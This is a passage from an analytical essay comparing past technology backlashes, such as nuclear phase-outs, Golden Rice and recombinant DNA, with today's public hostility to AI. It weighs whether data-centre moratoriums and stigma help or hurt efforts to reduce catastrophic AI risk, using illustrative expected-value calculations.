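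Germany has still not restarted a reactor. Reiche rules out a reversal during the current parliament but wants to preserve the country's nuclear expertise for future designs. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and other experts told the government that reactivating nuclear power was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). But repealing the law would not bring back a plant that engineers have spent years dismantling. A legally reversible restriction can thus become practically irreversible, at least for the equipment that already existed.

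Japan has gone further. In February 2025 the government dropped its aim of minimising reliance on nuclear power, partly because it expected AI data centres to need a lot of electricity. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government announced plans to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s. The world's largest nuclear plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, restarted one reactor in January 2026 after nearly 14 years offline. But according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026), only 15 of the country's 54 reactors have restarted.

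Japan still has some rational reasons for caution about nuclear power. The cooling pool beside the restarted reactor is 88% full of spent fuel, and the country has no workable plan for permanent waste disposal. In September 2026 the operator of another plant, Hamaoka, withdrew its application to restart two reactors after it emerged that the company had falsified earthquake data, so earlier distrust of the industry's assurances about earthquakes had some basis.

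Other governments are also reconsidering. South Korea suspended its own phase-out over concerns about energy security, Deschenes writes. Sweden has changed course and Denmark is reviewing a ban on nuclear plants that has been in place since 1985, according to Mondo's *Najluđi potez Angele Merkel*, a commentary sympathetic to nuclear power. Nuclear plants operate in 31 countries, and China is building 38 reactors.

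### Golden Rice and the cost of waiting

The most disturbing estimate of harm from a backlash concerns Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Researchers announced the first version of the rice in 2000, and campaigners against genetically modified food opposed it from the start.

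In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman tried to put a price on the delay by inferring how heavily India's government must have weighed the objections, rather than by observing the cost directly. A government that expects a crop to do more good than harm should approve it, unless it gains something by waiting, as it may when approval is hard to undo and better information could arrive. Their model includes the value of waiting. Since India had not approved the rice, they reasoned, its government must have perceived costs large enough to outweigh the health benefits. The model puts those perceived costs at $199 million a year or more for about a decade. Over the same period, they estimate, Indians lost about 1.4 million years of life that the rice could have saved.

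The $199 million measures the political strength of the opposition, assuming the government weighed costs and benefits consistently. It should not be added to the lives lost as a further harm. The 1.4 million depends on guesses about how many families would have grown and eaten an unfamiliar yellow rice, and how many children would have got vitamin A from another source, such as capsules.

Both figures also assume the rice was ready, but Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argue in *Disembedding grain* (2017) that it wasn't. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a far richer one arrived only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that farmers plant, and some of the resulting plants had poor yields. Governments can't be blamed for refusing to approve the rice before it was finished.

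Supporters of the rice reply that opposition slowed the technical work too. Strict rules made each field trial slow and expensive, so a breeder who had picked the wrong line of plants could lose years before switching to another, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines. The delay therefore can't be divided neatly into a political part and a technical part. If farmers could have had a good variety for only two of the ten years without the opposition, and the loss was spread evenly, the opposition would have caused the loss of 280,000 years of life rather than 1.4 million, which is still a terrible loss for the children affected.

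The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in 2024. More than two decades after it was first announced, the rice has hardly reached the people it was meant for.

### Europe relaxes its rules on some crops

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s and adopted a strict law in 2001. Its farmers still grow almost none, though they feed their animals imported modified soya. North and South American farmers adopted the crops on a very large scale.

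Gene editing then gave breeders a way to change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law covered gene-edited plants as well. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on a compromise. It would exempt plants from most of the 2001 law if their edits could also have come about through ordinary breeding, but not if they had larger changes or were edited to survive weedkillers. The new rules would start to apply two years after entering into force, so no earlier than the end of 2027.

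The rules loosened only when a new technique arrived, and they remain in place for the crops that people originally objected to. Long restrictions often weaken this way, because lawmakers find it easier to exempt something new than to say that the old fear was exaggerated.

### A pause that ended

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and scientists largely complied. The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger, but the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. American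 funders turned the agreement into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared.

The halt lasted about seven months and probably did little harm. Genentech, founded in 1976, produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982. Still, the guidelines pushed some work elsewhere. A Harvard team that wanted to use the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England, because the guidelines required more containment than it had at home.

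Scientists imposed the Asilomar halt on themselves and wanted it to end, so it was not a public backlash. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, came closer to one. In 1976 the city council, alarmed by plans for a new laboratory at Harvard, halted the more hazardous kinds of recombinant DNA research within the city. It appointed a panel of residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The panel recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards, the council agreed in early 1977, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

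Both halts covered a defined set of experiments, and in each case someone was responsible for deciding what would happen next. Residents who distrusted Harvard got rules they had helped write. Germany's 2011 moratorium also began as temporary, but the government used the time to make it permanent, so a short deadline doesn't guarantee that a halt will end.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Restriction | Estimated harm | Duration | Did other countries go on? |
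|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear power | Fukushima, after decades of protest | Closure of all reactors by 2023 | €3–8 billion a year; about 1,100 deaths a year in the earlier version of the study | 15 years so far, with no restart | Yes |
| Japanese nuclear power | Fukushima | Halt to all reactors by May 2012 | 1,280 deaths in 21 cities from higher prices; 7,710 a year from energy saving | 15 of 54 reactors back by 2026 | Yes |
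| Golden Rice | Opposition to modified food | No approval in India; Philippine permit revoked | Up to 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade | Over 20 years, partly for technical reasons | Yes with other modified crops, hardly with this one |
| Modified crops in the EU | Distrust of modified food | Very few approvals for planting | No comparable estimate | Over 25 years, with a partial relaxation agreed | Yes |
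| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own warnings | Voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments | Probably small | Seven months, then guidelines that loosened | Mostly no, since scientists abroad paused too |

The evidence supports the first claim. Even with a generous allowance for errors in the estimates, restrictions that most people in a rich democracy supported appear to have caused thousands of deaths, and possibly many more.

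The record supports the second claim less well. Restrictions have lasted for decades within a country or a group of countries, and governments have lifted them slowly and in part. But none of these lasting restrictions covered the whole world, and the oldest of them is about 40 years old. The only halt that came close to being worldwide ended within a year. We therefore can't tell from this record, or from Heninger's, what would happen over centuries.

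Some governments may have changed course further than others partly because the public could see the losses more easily. Japan's voters could see what they were paying for electricity, and an oil crisis drew their attention to it. Families who might have eaten Golden Rice had no similar way to see the vitamin A they were missing. A restriction on AI that raised prices would probably meet resistance fairly soon, but one that prevented a drug from being discovered might meet none, because no patient would know that the drug had been possible.

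### Famous failures and forgotten ones

These cases are a poor guide to how often a backlash lasts, because people study the ones that did. Suppose that, of 20 large backlashes against new technologies, three led to restrictions that lasted more than 20 years. A historian who picked the five most famous would probably include all three and conclude that 60% of backlashes last, when the true figure is 15%. In vitro fertilisation met fierce religious and ethical condemnation in the 1970s, but it is now routine in much of the world, and few people cite it as an example of a backlash.

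The selection may also exaggerate the harm. Economists have more reason to study a closure that looks like a mistake than one that looks sensible. When a restriction prevents a disaster, researchers usually have no harm to count. The United States kept the drug thalidomide off the market around 1960, and Americans know what they escaped only because other countries sold it and thousands of babies were born with severe deformities. If one country's caution helped to prevent an AI catastrophe that would have killed everyone, no other country would have suffered that catastrophe, so there would be no comparison to show what the caution had achieved.

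### What carries over to AI

The harm from closing a reactor depended on what replaced it. Germany would have lost far fewer lives if it had replaced its reactors with wind turbines rather than coal. In most uses of AI, something else can do part of the job. If a hospital refuses a diagnostic tool, a doctor still reads the scan, so the harm is the difference between the doctor's reading and the tool's. Coal kills people who live near the power station, whereas most substitutes for AI are just slower or more expensive. This suggests that a typical restriction on AI would do less damage than the German closures did, though a restriction on medical research could do much more.

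AI also has more people with a reason to defend it than nuclear power had in Germany. About half of American adults use chatbots and would notice if they disappeared, whereas Germans could not tell which of their electricity came from a reactor. The four firms that owned Germany's reactors also owned coal and gas plants, and Jarvis and colleagues found that the closures raised fossil-fuel plants' profits, which probably weakened the firms' opposition. An AI company would have no similar gain to offset its losses if a government banned its most advanced models.

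Competition between countries should make a lasting worldwide ban less likely still. Germany could give up nuclear power without falling behind militarily, and it could import electricity from neighbours that had kept their reactors. A government that gave up advanced AI might fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. AI development would also be easier to restart, because a company can store a trained model and its training code, while a dismantled reactor takes a decade or more to replace. However, Barnett worries that the jump in capability at the end of a halt would grow the longer the halt lasted. If so, a restart might look too dangerous to allow even if it were technically easy.

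The nuclear record is too reassuring a guide to AI, because no country lost the main source of its future progress when it closed its reactors. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year worldwide, a global halt of 14 years, about as long as Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was shut, would lead to 14 million deaths. That is roughly a thousand times as many as the German closures would cause over the same period at 1,100 deaths a year. Nobody knows whether AI would save that many people, but if it would, even a temporary halt could do enormous harm.

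## Whether a backlash makes catastrophe less or more likely

Someone whose first priority is preventing catastrophe might accept a halt to AI development that led to millions of deaths if it made extinction much less likely. But people who share that priority disagree about whether public hostility to AI reduces the risk of extinction. Some expect it to slow dangerous research and bring voters to their side. Others expect it to produce laws that leave the danger unaddressed and use up the political will for better ones.

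Small political shifts could matter a great deal. Suppose a law that gave inspectors access to the most powerful systems would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.5%. If public anger raised the law's chance of passing from 20% to 30%, the risk would fall by 0.05 percentage points. If the anger made the law a partisan issue and lowered its chance to 10%, the risk would rise by the same amount. Under Bostrom's formula, with a billion-year future, either change matters as much as 500,000 years of delay. A funder who accepts that formula should care more about which laws result when towns refuse data centres than about how many data centres they refuse.

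### Stigma as a brake

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that moral disgust could slow advanced AI more than formal bans would. He expected this disgust to arise from job losses, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, or violence committed with AI tools. People would then see AI research as evil, rather than merely risky, and shun the people doing it.

Miller expected many AI researchers to leave the field once their friends and families despised their work, since they are used to high status and could easily find jobs in computer games or cybersecurity. Investors would avoid AI as some already avoid tobacco and weapons, and companies that supply chips, cloud computing or legal advice would fear being tainted too. He also thought governments would find it easier to agree on a ban, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War. Enforcing it would not take the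 police state that Barnett feared, because ordinary people would report anyone who broke the ban.

He took no position in the essay on whether this would be good. In the discussion that followed, he hoped for enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone got hurt. Another participant doubted that anybody could control public anger so precisely, which seems right.

Three years later, hostility to AI is widespread, but spending on data centres is still rising. Miller's mechanism may need more time, or stronger disapproval than the unease pollsters find. It would also have to work in China, as he recognised.

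Stigma could also weaken safety work. Miller notes that researchers who stay in controversial fields tend to be thick-skinned, and those who leave a laboratory on moral grounds may be the ones most worried about safety. In a hypothetical laboratory, 900 researchers make AI systems more powerful and 100 make them safer. If stigma drives away 30% of the safety researchers and 10% of the others, the laboratory will develop powerful systems more slowly, but its safety work will shrink even more. Nobody has measured who would leave, so it's unclear whether the slower laboratory would be less dangerous.

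### Starting from what people already fear

Supporters of a broad coalition want anger about AI to lead to laws, not just slower research. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to drop warnings of extinction, which they think fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. Their test of messages on 1,063 people supported talking about lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health instead. But some of the researchers are campaigners themselves, and people who say in a survey that they are worried about their jobs may not want inspections of AI laboratories.

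The journalism site Transformer makes the case at greater length in *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article describes a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these symptoms of a few unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power, and he thinks people who fear extinction are worried about the same thing. One of Miller's readers similarly wrote that even a well-controlled superintelligence would look like losing one's job, extended to the whole human species.

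This is partly true, because a company that answers to nobody can ignore both its neighbours and its own safety researchers. But a publicly owned laboratory with union jobs and a quiet data centre could meet all the protesters' demands and still build a system that it couldn't control.

The better argument for a coalition is that experts working without public support have had trouble keeping the policies they won. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act among the successes of this "inside game". President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Politicians lose little support by abandoning a policy that few voters know about.

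McCoy adds that Congress will do something about AI regardless, and that the organised groups that get involved will shape what it does. Those groups would still have to agree on what to ask for. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that very different organisations can stay together in the climate movement because they all want to limit warming. She wonders whether striking screenwriters, people who live beside data centres and researchers who fear superintelligence could ever agree on one aim.

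### What a movement might do to its own cause

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht says he thinks they couldn't, and that trying would do harm. A movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, since its members tend to treat changing it as a betrayal. But useful AI policy changes with the technology. Leicht points out that if campaigners had built a movement around stopping at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, their demand would already be unworkable.

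The members also could not tell whether they were winning, because nobody can see a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and use the count to persuade supporters to move on from seatbelts to speed limits. Leicht expects a movement without such a measure to drift towards issues its members can see and already care about, such as inequality or the environment. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with any law presented as AI regulation, even if it did not reduce the risk of extinction.

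Leicht also fears that funded campaigns could discredit the public support that already exists. In 2025, the Senate considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from passing their own AI laws. Popular opposition, voiced by figures on the populist right such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, helped persuade 99 senators to reject it. Leicht thinks this worked because the opposition was plainly genuine. If foundations that fund AI safety had spent the previous year organising it, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the calls from voters as a paid campaign.

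This is a good argument against manufacturing a movement, but much of the hostility in 2026 grew without help from safety funders. The Senate vote also weakens Leicht's worry about precision. The voters who objected did not need to understand how AI systems might escape control, because they only had to oppose a bad bill. An imprecise movement would go wrong when drafting a good one, which requires detail. Leicht would support narrower groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

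The vote also shows what AI safety could lose if it became a party cause. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in America and that his movement must avoid this "at all costs". Overall opinion polls might not reveal such a split. For example, if two parties are equal in size and 60% of each party's voters favour safety inspections, a campaign led by one party could raise support among its own voters to 90% and lower it to 30% among the other's. Overall support would still be 60%, but only one party's legislators would have a reason to vote for inspections. Opinion on data centres in Wisconsin has already begun to divide in this way.

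Violence could discredit the cause more suddenly. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, while many social media users with no connection to AI safety cheered it. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better alternative to violence, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect against oil executives. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because few climate campaigners say that a handful of companies may kill everyone within a few years.

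Careless words can also do damage. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language.

Extreme protest sometimes helps moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to campaign for better-insulated homes and was very unpopular. Social Change Lab nevertheless credits it with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, and moderate groups later won real policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public sees the moderates as clearly separate from the radicals, but he doubts it would happen in AI safety, where the same funders might pay for both. There seems to be no study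 yet of how the attack on Altman's house affected support for regulation.

### Winning support with false claims

Andy Masley writes about the environmental effects of AI and is also worried about extinction. People often ask him why he corrects mistakes about data centres when those mistakes turn the public against AI companies. He thinks, without much confidence, that the backlash against data centres is neutral or somewhat harmful for safety.

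One of Masley's reasons is that exaggerated claims about waste make AI seem useless. Someone who thinks a chatbot wastes water and electricity on worthless answers will find it hard to believe that a later version could be dangerously capable. They may also refuse to try it, and so never see how fast the systems are improving. This seems plausible, though his evidence is his own experience rather than a survey.

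He also worries that voters will see a candidate who wants to ban data centres as tougher on AI companies than one who wants to regulate the most powerful models. Legislators who have passed a moratorium may then feel that they have dealt with AI, and treat a bill about dangerous models as unnecessary. He admits that the public might get both the moratorium and the bill.

False claims are also a poor foundation because a campaign that recruits people by telling them a data centre will dry up their wells loses them when a hydrologist shows that it won't. Even if the claim is true, the company can install a cooling system that uses little water and keep training the same models. Worries about water can give campaigners some influence over where and how a company builds data centres, but not much over the models it trains in them.

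Masley's last reason is about trust. Many listeners already find it absurd that machines may soon out-think people and threaten their survival, so those who argue for this idea could lose credibility if they were caught repeating bad statistics about water. As far as he knows, no AI safety group repeats them, and nobody senior in the field has asked him to keep quiet. He is therefore warning against a temptation, and his argument gives no reason to avoid people who oppose data centres, since a campaigner can tell them the truth about water and still ask for their help with inspections.

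### A national halt to data centres

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that tests these arguments, because it combines local complaints about data centres with the fear of extinction. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Mother Jones (2026) notes that this distinguishes it from many moratoriums proposed in state legislatures, which are about the environment and local communities.

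The draft text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way. That is far stricter than most state and local measures, which, as Brookings observes, don't slow projects that have already started. The act would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts that either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or cools its equipment with liquid. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, a policy advocate at Public Knowledge, objects that this would catch many centres that mainly do other things, such as general cloud computing.

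The halt would end only when Congress had passed laws that met several conditions and expressly lifted it. The government would have to review AI products before their release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and get the consent of local communities. Only the product review is aimed at catastrophe. If Congress agreed on a strict safety review but not on union jobs, the halt would continue.

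The bill would leave existing data centres running. A company that couldn't build more could move computers from serving customers to training new models, and keep looking for training methods that need less computing power.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company uses 20% of its computers for its largest training run. In normal times, each year its stock of computers triples and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result, so its effective training power grows sixfold. Under a halt, the stock stays fixed, but the company raises the share it uses for training to 60%, which triples its training power once. Better methods still double its effective training power every year.

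| Length of the halt | Effective training power without the halt | With the halt | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 times today's | 6 times | None |
| 2 years | 36 times | 12 times | 7 months |
| 4 years | 1,296 times | 48 times | 22 months |

On these assumptions, a short halt would achieve little and a long one more, because the company can triple training's share of its computing power only once. Doing so would halve the share left for everything else, from 80% to 40%. Customers would notice slower and more expensive services, while the training that worries Masley continued. In practice, a company probably couldn't sustain such a large shift for long, because customers pay for the computers, so the delay would probably be longer than the table shows.

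Halts in single states do much less. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centres elsewhere. Masley adds that the most advanced training happens at perhaps a dozen sites and that, as far as he knows, no local refusal has affected any of them.

Halting data centre construction in one country may move the work abroad. When Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, building continued elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser expects an American halt to have the same effect, and thinks the United States would lose the influence it gets from hosting the data centres.

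To prevent this, the bill would ban American companies from exporting chips, computers or networking equipment for use in AI to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the halt. The ban would start as soon as the bill passed, before the United States had such laws itself. Because the required laws cover local consent, union jobs and a ban on subsidies, hardly any country would qualify, even one with excellent safety rules. Purser objects that this would use up American influence over the chip supply on labour and environmental policies that other countries don't want. She also warns that long export bans encourage countries such as China to make their own chips.

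The ban would still make it much harder to move the work abroad in the first few years, when other countries would depend most on American technology. Masley says he could be wrong about the backlash mainly if it leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which might be part of a good policy. Sanders's bill has both, but it provides no money for safety research, and extra time lowers the risk only if somebody uses it to make AI safer. Purser would rather Congress funded a safety institute with the power to test the most advanced models, protected whistleblowers, and tightened chip controls without the other conditions.

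The bill had not become law by the end of November, so its effects so far have been political. Purser thinks the bill could make AI safety look like a left-wing issue just when it needs support from both parties, or could push Republicans to think harder about AI. Opponents responded quickly. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) called the bill heavy-handed, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services".

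Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group that favours AI safeguards, saw a possible benefit in the backlash. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the White House was taking a risk by relying on very limited regulation, because if that failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment". This is another example of the radical flank effect, with Senator Bernie Sanders in the role of the protesters. An industry that fears a total halt has more reason to accept inspections.

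A reader of Purser's essay defended the bill as a way to build a coalition. People drawn to it by their electricity bills hear about the dangers of superintelligence from someone who takes their complaint seriously. Sanders's own statements have shifted toward those dangers. In February, a statement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders welcoming a moratorium in Denver put land, water and electricity costs first. By September he had a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until new federal safety rules were in place (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). After the midterms he told the Senate that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

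This is encouraging for supporters of a coalition, but Sanders had been talking to people who fear extinction, including Yudkowsky and Soares, whom he met in Berkeley that February. Concern about the electricity grid didn't lead him to his position. Nobody has shown that his supporters' views changed in the same way. The September bill is better targeted than the March one because it restricts dangerous systems rather than data centres. The March bill was useful if it helped make people willing to consider the September one, but not if voters remember only the fight over data centres.

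### Does one worry crowd out another?

Much of this dispute depends on how people divide their attention. People who work on present harms from AI, such as biased hiring systems, have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. People who fear extinction now complain that talk of data centres distracts from the risk of extinction. Both groups assume that when people worry more about one problem, they worry less about the other.

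Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first complaint in the Zurich experiments. According to DIZH, the 10,800 participants came from the United States and Britain. The two researchers registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose their tests after seeing the results. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Those who saw the headlines about catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants started out much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

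The samples were large and the result is clear, at least for what people say after reading a headline. In remarks published by the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. But although a person can worry about two things at once, a legislative committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

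Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for effects on institutions in 2023, after a spring of heavily publicised warnings about extinction. He found that advocates and organisations concerned with present harms had mostly attracted at least as many Google searches as before. The best-known advocates also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In a statistical model of the search data, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction went with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. He couldn't distinguish most other effects from zero.

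Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms. Biden's executive order, issued in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as more extreme risks. Grunewald did find one sign that extinction risks were crowding out present harms. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. He thought this was partly because they were sensible topics for an international meeting.

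Grunewald called each piece of evidence weak. The main difficulty is that every kind of interest in AI was growing fast, which could hide a loss. If funding for work on present harms rose from $50 million to $80 million in a year, but would have reached $100 million without talk of extinction, that talk cost the field $20 million even though its budget grew by more than half. Grunewald tries to allow for this growth in his model, but he admits that the model probably leaves out other causes.

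Neither piece of work settles whether the data-centre backlash hurts efforts to prevent catastrophe. Both examine whether fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms, whereas Masley fears that present harms draw attention away from extinction. The two effects may differ. Most people already worry more about present harms, so a small amount of talk about extinction may leave that worry intact, while a large, angry campaign about electricity bills could fill a legislature's time. Researchers could test this by following similar legislatures over several years to see whether those that restrict data centres become more or less likely to regulate advanced AI.

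### What produced the laws

Existing laws fall into two groups with fairly separate histories. Those about data centres mostly respond to local complaints. New York's pause on large data centres is meant to give the state time to write rules that protect the environment and the electricity grid, according to Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. The pause doesn't address what AI systems can do, and as the headline suggests, it can't have stopped much existing work there.

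California's law on advanced AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of dangers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law that December, seven months before she paused data centres, and Illinois has since passed one too. California's law doesn't halt development or require a company to get permission before it trains a system, but it gives outsiders a better chance of learning about a danger in time.

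California and New York enacted their laws before the AI incidents of summer 2026 and before most of the rise in opposition to data centres, so neither development can have caused those laws. Warnings from experts and laboratory staff are a more plausible cause in California. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported a stricter bill there in 2024. Newsom vetoed it but asked a group of academics for advice, and their report informed the law he signed a year later.

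General unease about AI probably helped indirectly. If Congress had blocked state AI regulation in the summer of 2025, California might have had no law to sign that September. Voters who disliked AI for many different reasons helped keep states free to regulate it, and specialists then worked out what the law should contain. This is close to what supporters of a coalition hope for, although there was no formal coalition.

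The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is harder to explain. It came after the summer's incidents and shortly before an election, at a time when AI was unpopular. That same month, a former Anthropic employee warned publicly that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Any of these could have moved the White House or the companies, and they came too close together for timing to show which did. The companies may also have hoped that a voluntary agreement would spare them a binding law. If it does, the pressure that produced the accord will have made stricter rules less likely.

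Sanders's March bill draws on nearly every concern about AI. Its list of warnings about "catastrophic consequences" quotes or cites ten prominent people, most of them technology executives. Six of the ten entries are about jobs, and only one, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, explicitly mentions the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The bill uses statements by AI laboratory leaders to support demands that mostly came from elsewhere, which is the kind of mixture Leicht warned about.

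Incidents can strengthen the case for safety laws, but only if the public can trust what it hears about them. In his speech after the midterms, Sanders cited recent failures in banking, air travel and email as a possible sign of worse to come. The Trump administration denied that the failures were major coordinated cyberattacks. If investigators find that AI had nothing to do with them, opponents of regulation will use the mistake to attack the rest of his case. Some members of Congress have asked Trump to bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could investigate the failures and report their causes.

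## A worked comparison of where the next unit of effort should go

A backlash can cause deaths by delaying medicines, and it can raise or lower the chance that AI kills everyone. To compare these effects, a funder has to put a number on each. All the inputs below are illustrative. Some are close to published estimates and others are guesses, but working through them shows which ones determine the ranking.

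### Counting only people now alive

| Input | Illustrative value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People alive | 8.2 billion | Close to the real figure |
| Chance that AI causes extinction | 5% | Median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers |
| Chance that a backlash delays AI's main benefits by ten years | 30% | Guess |
| Deaths per year worldwide | 60 million | Close to the real figure |
| Share of those deaths that AI would prevent | 10% | Guess |

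The expected deaths from extinction are

8.2 billion × 0.05 = 410 million

and the expected deaths from the delay are

0.30 × 10 × 0.10 × 60 million = 18 million

The expected loss of life from extinction is therefore about 23 times as large. The two would be equal if the chance of extinction were about 0.22% (18 million divided by 8.2 billion). At 0.5%, a tenth of the survey figure, extinction would still be the larger problem.

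Changing any other single input can't reverse that result. If the delay were certain, it would cause 60 million deaths. If AI would prevent every death rather than a tenth of them, a 30% chance of the delay would mean 180 million expected deaths. But two moderate changes together are enough. With a 1% chance of extinction and an AI that would prevent half of all deaths, the expected deaths are 82 million from extinction and 90 million from the delay.

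Counting deaths also treats all deaths alike. Suppose the average person would lose 40 years of life to extinction, while the patients who die during the delay, many of them old, would lose 15. The break-even chance of extinction then falls to about 0.08%. It would rise if the delayed medicines could add centuries to people's lives, as Bostrom hopes.

### If the backlash changes the risk

One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths among people now alive. If a backlash raises or lowers the risk by that much, the change in expected deaths is more than four times the 18 million deaths from the delay.

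That comparison is a little unfair, because the 18 million already allows for a 70% chance that no delay happens. If the risk shifts only when the delay happens, the shift should be compared with the full 60 million deaths the delay would directly cause, and it is still larger, at 82 million. A delay that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would save 22 million lives on balance, while one that raised it to 6% would lose 142 million. The delay does more good than harm if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.73 percentage points.

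Cutting the risk from 5% to 4% would remove a fifth of it. Ten more years of safety research might achieve that if governments and companies used the time well, but nobody can be confident that they would. So even a funder who knew exactly how many patients would die because of a delay might still not know whether the delay did more harm than good.

### Counting the long-term future

Longtermists measure a loss as a share of the future's potential value. Suppose again that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, which would lose all of that value. Suppose also that a backlash has a 1% chance of making humanity give up advanced AI permanently, which would lose 80% of it. The expected loss is then 5% from extinction and 0.8% from permanent relinquishment. If the future would last a billion years, a 30% chance of a ten-year delay adds only 0.0000003%.

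With these illustrative inputs, extinction is the larger loss unless the chance of relinquishment is above 6.25% or the chance of extinction is below 0.8%. The table shows what happens when some inputs change.

| View | Change to the inputs | Expected loss from extinction | Expected loss from backlash | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people | None | 410 million deaths | 18 million deaths | Extinction |
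| Existing people | 0.1% chance of extinction | 8.2 million | 18 million | Backlash |
| Existing people | AI would prevent all deaths | 410 million | 180 million | Extinction |
| Long-term | None | 5% of the future | 0.8% of the future | Extinction |
| Long-term | 10% chance of relinquishment | 5% | 8% | Backlash |
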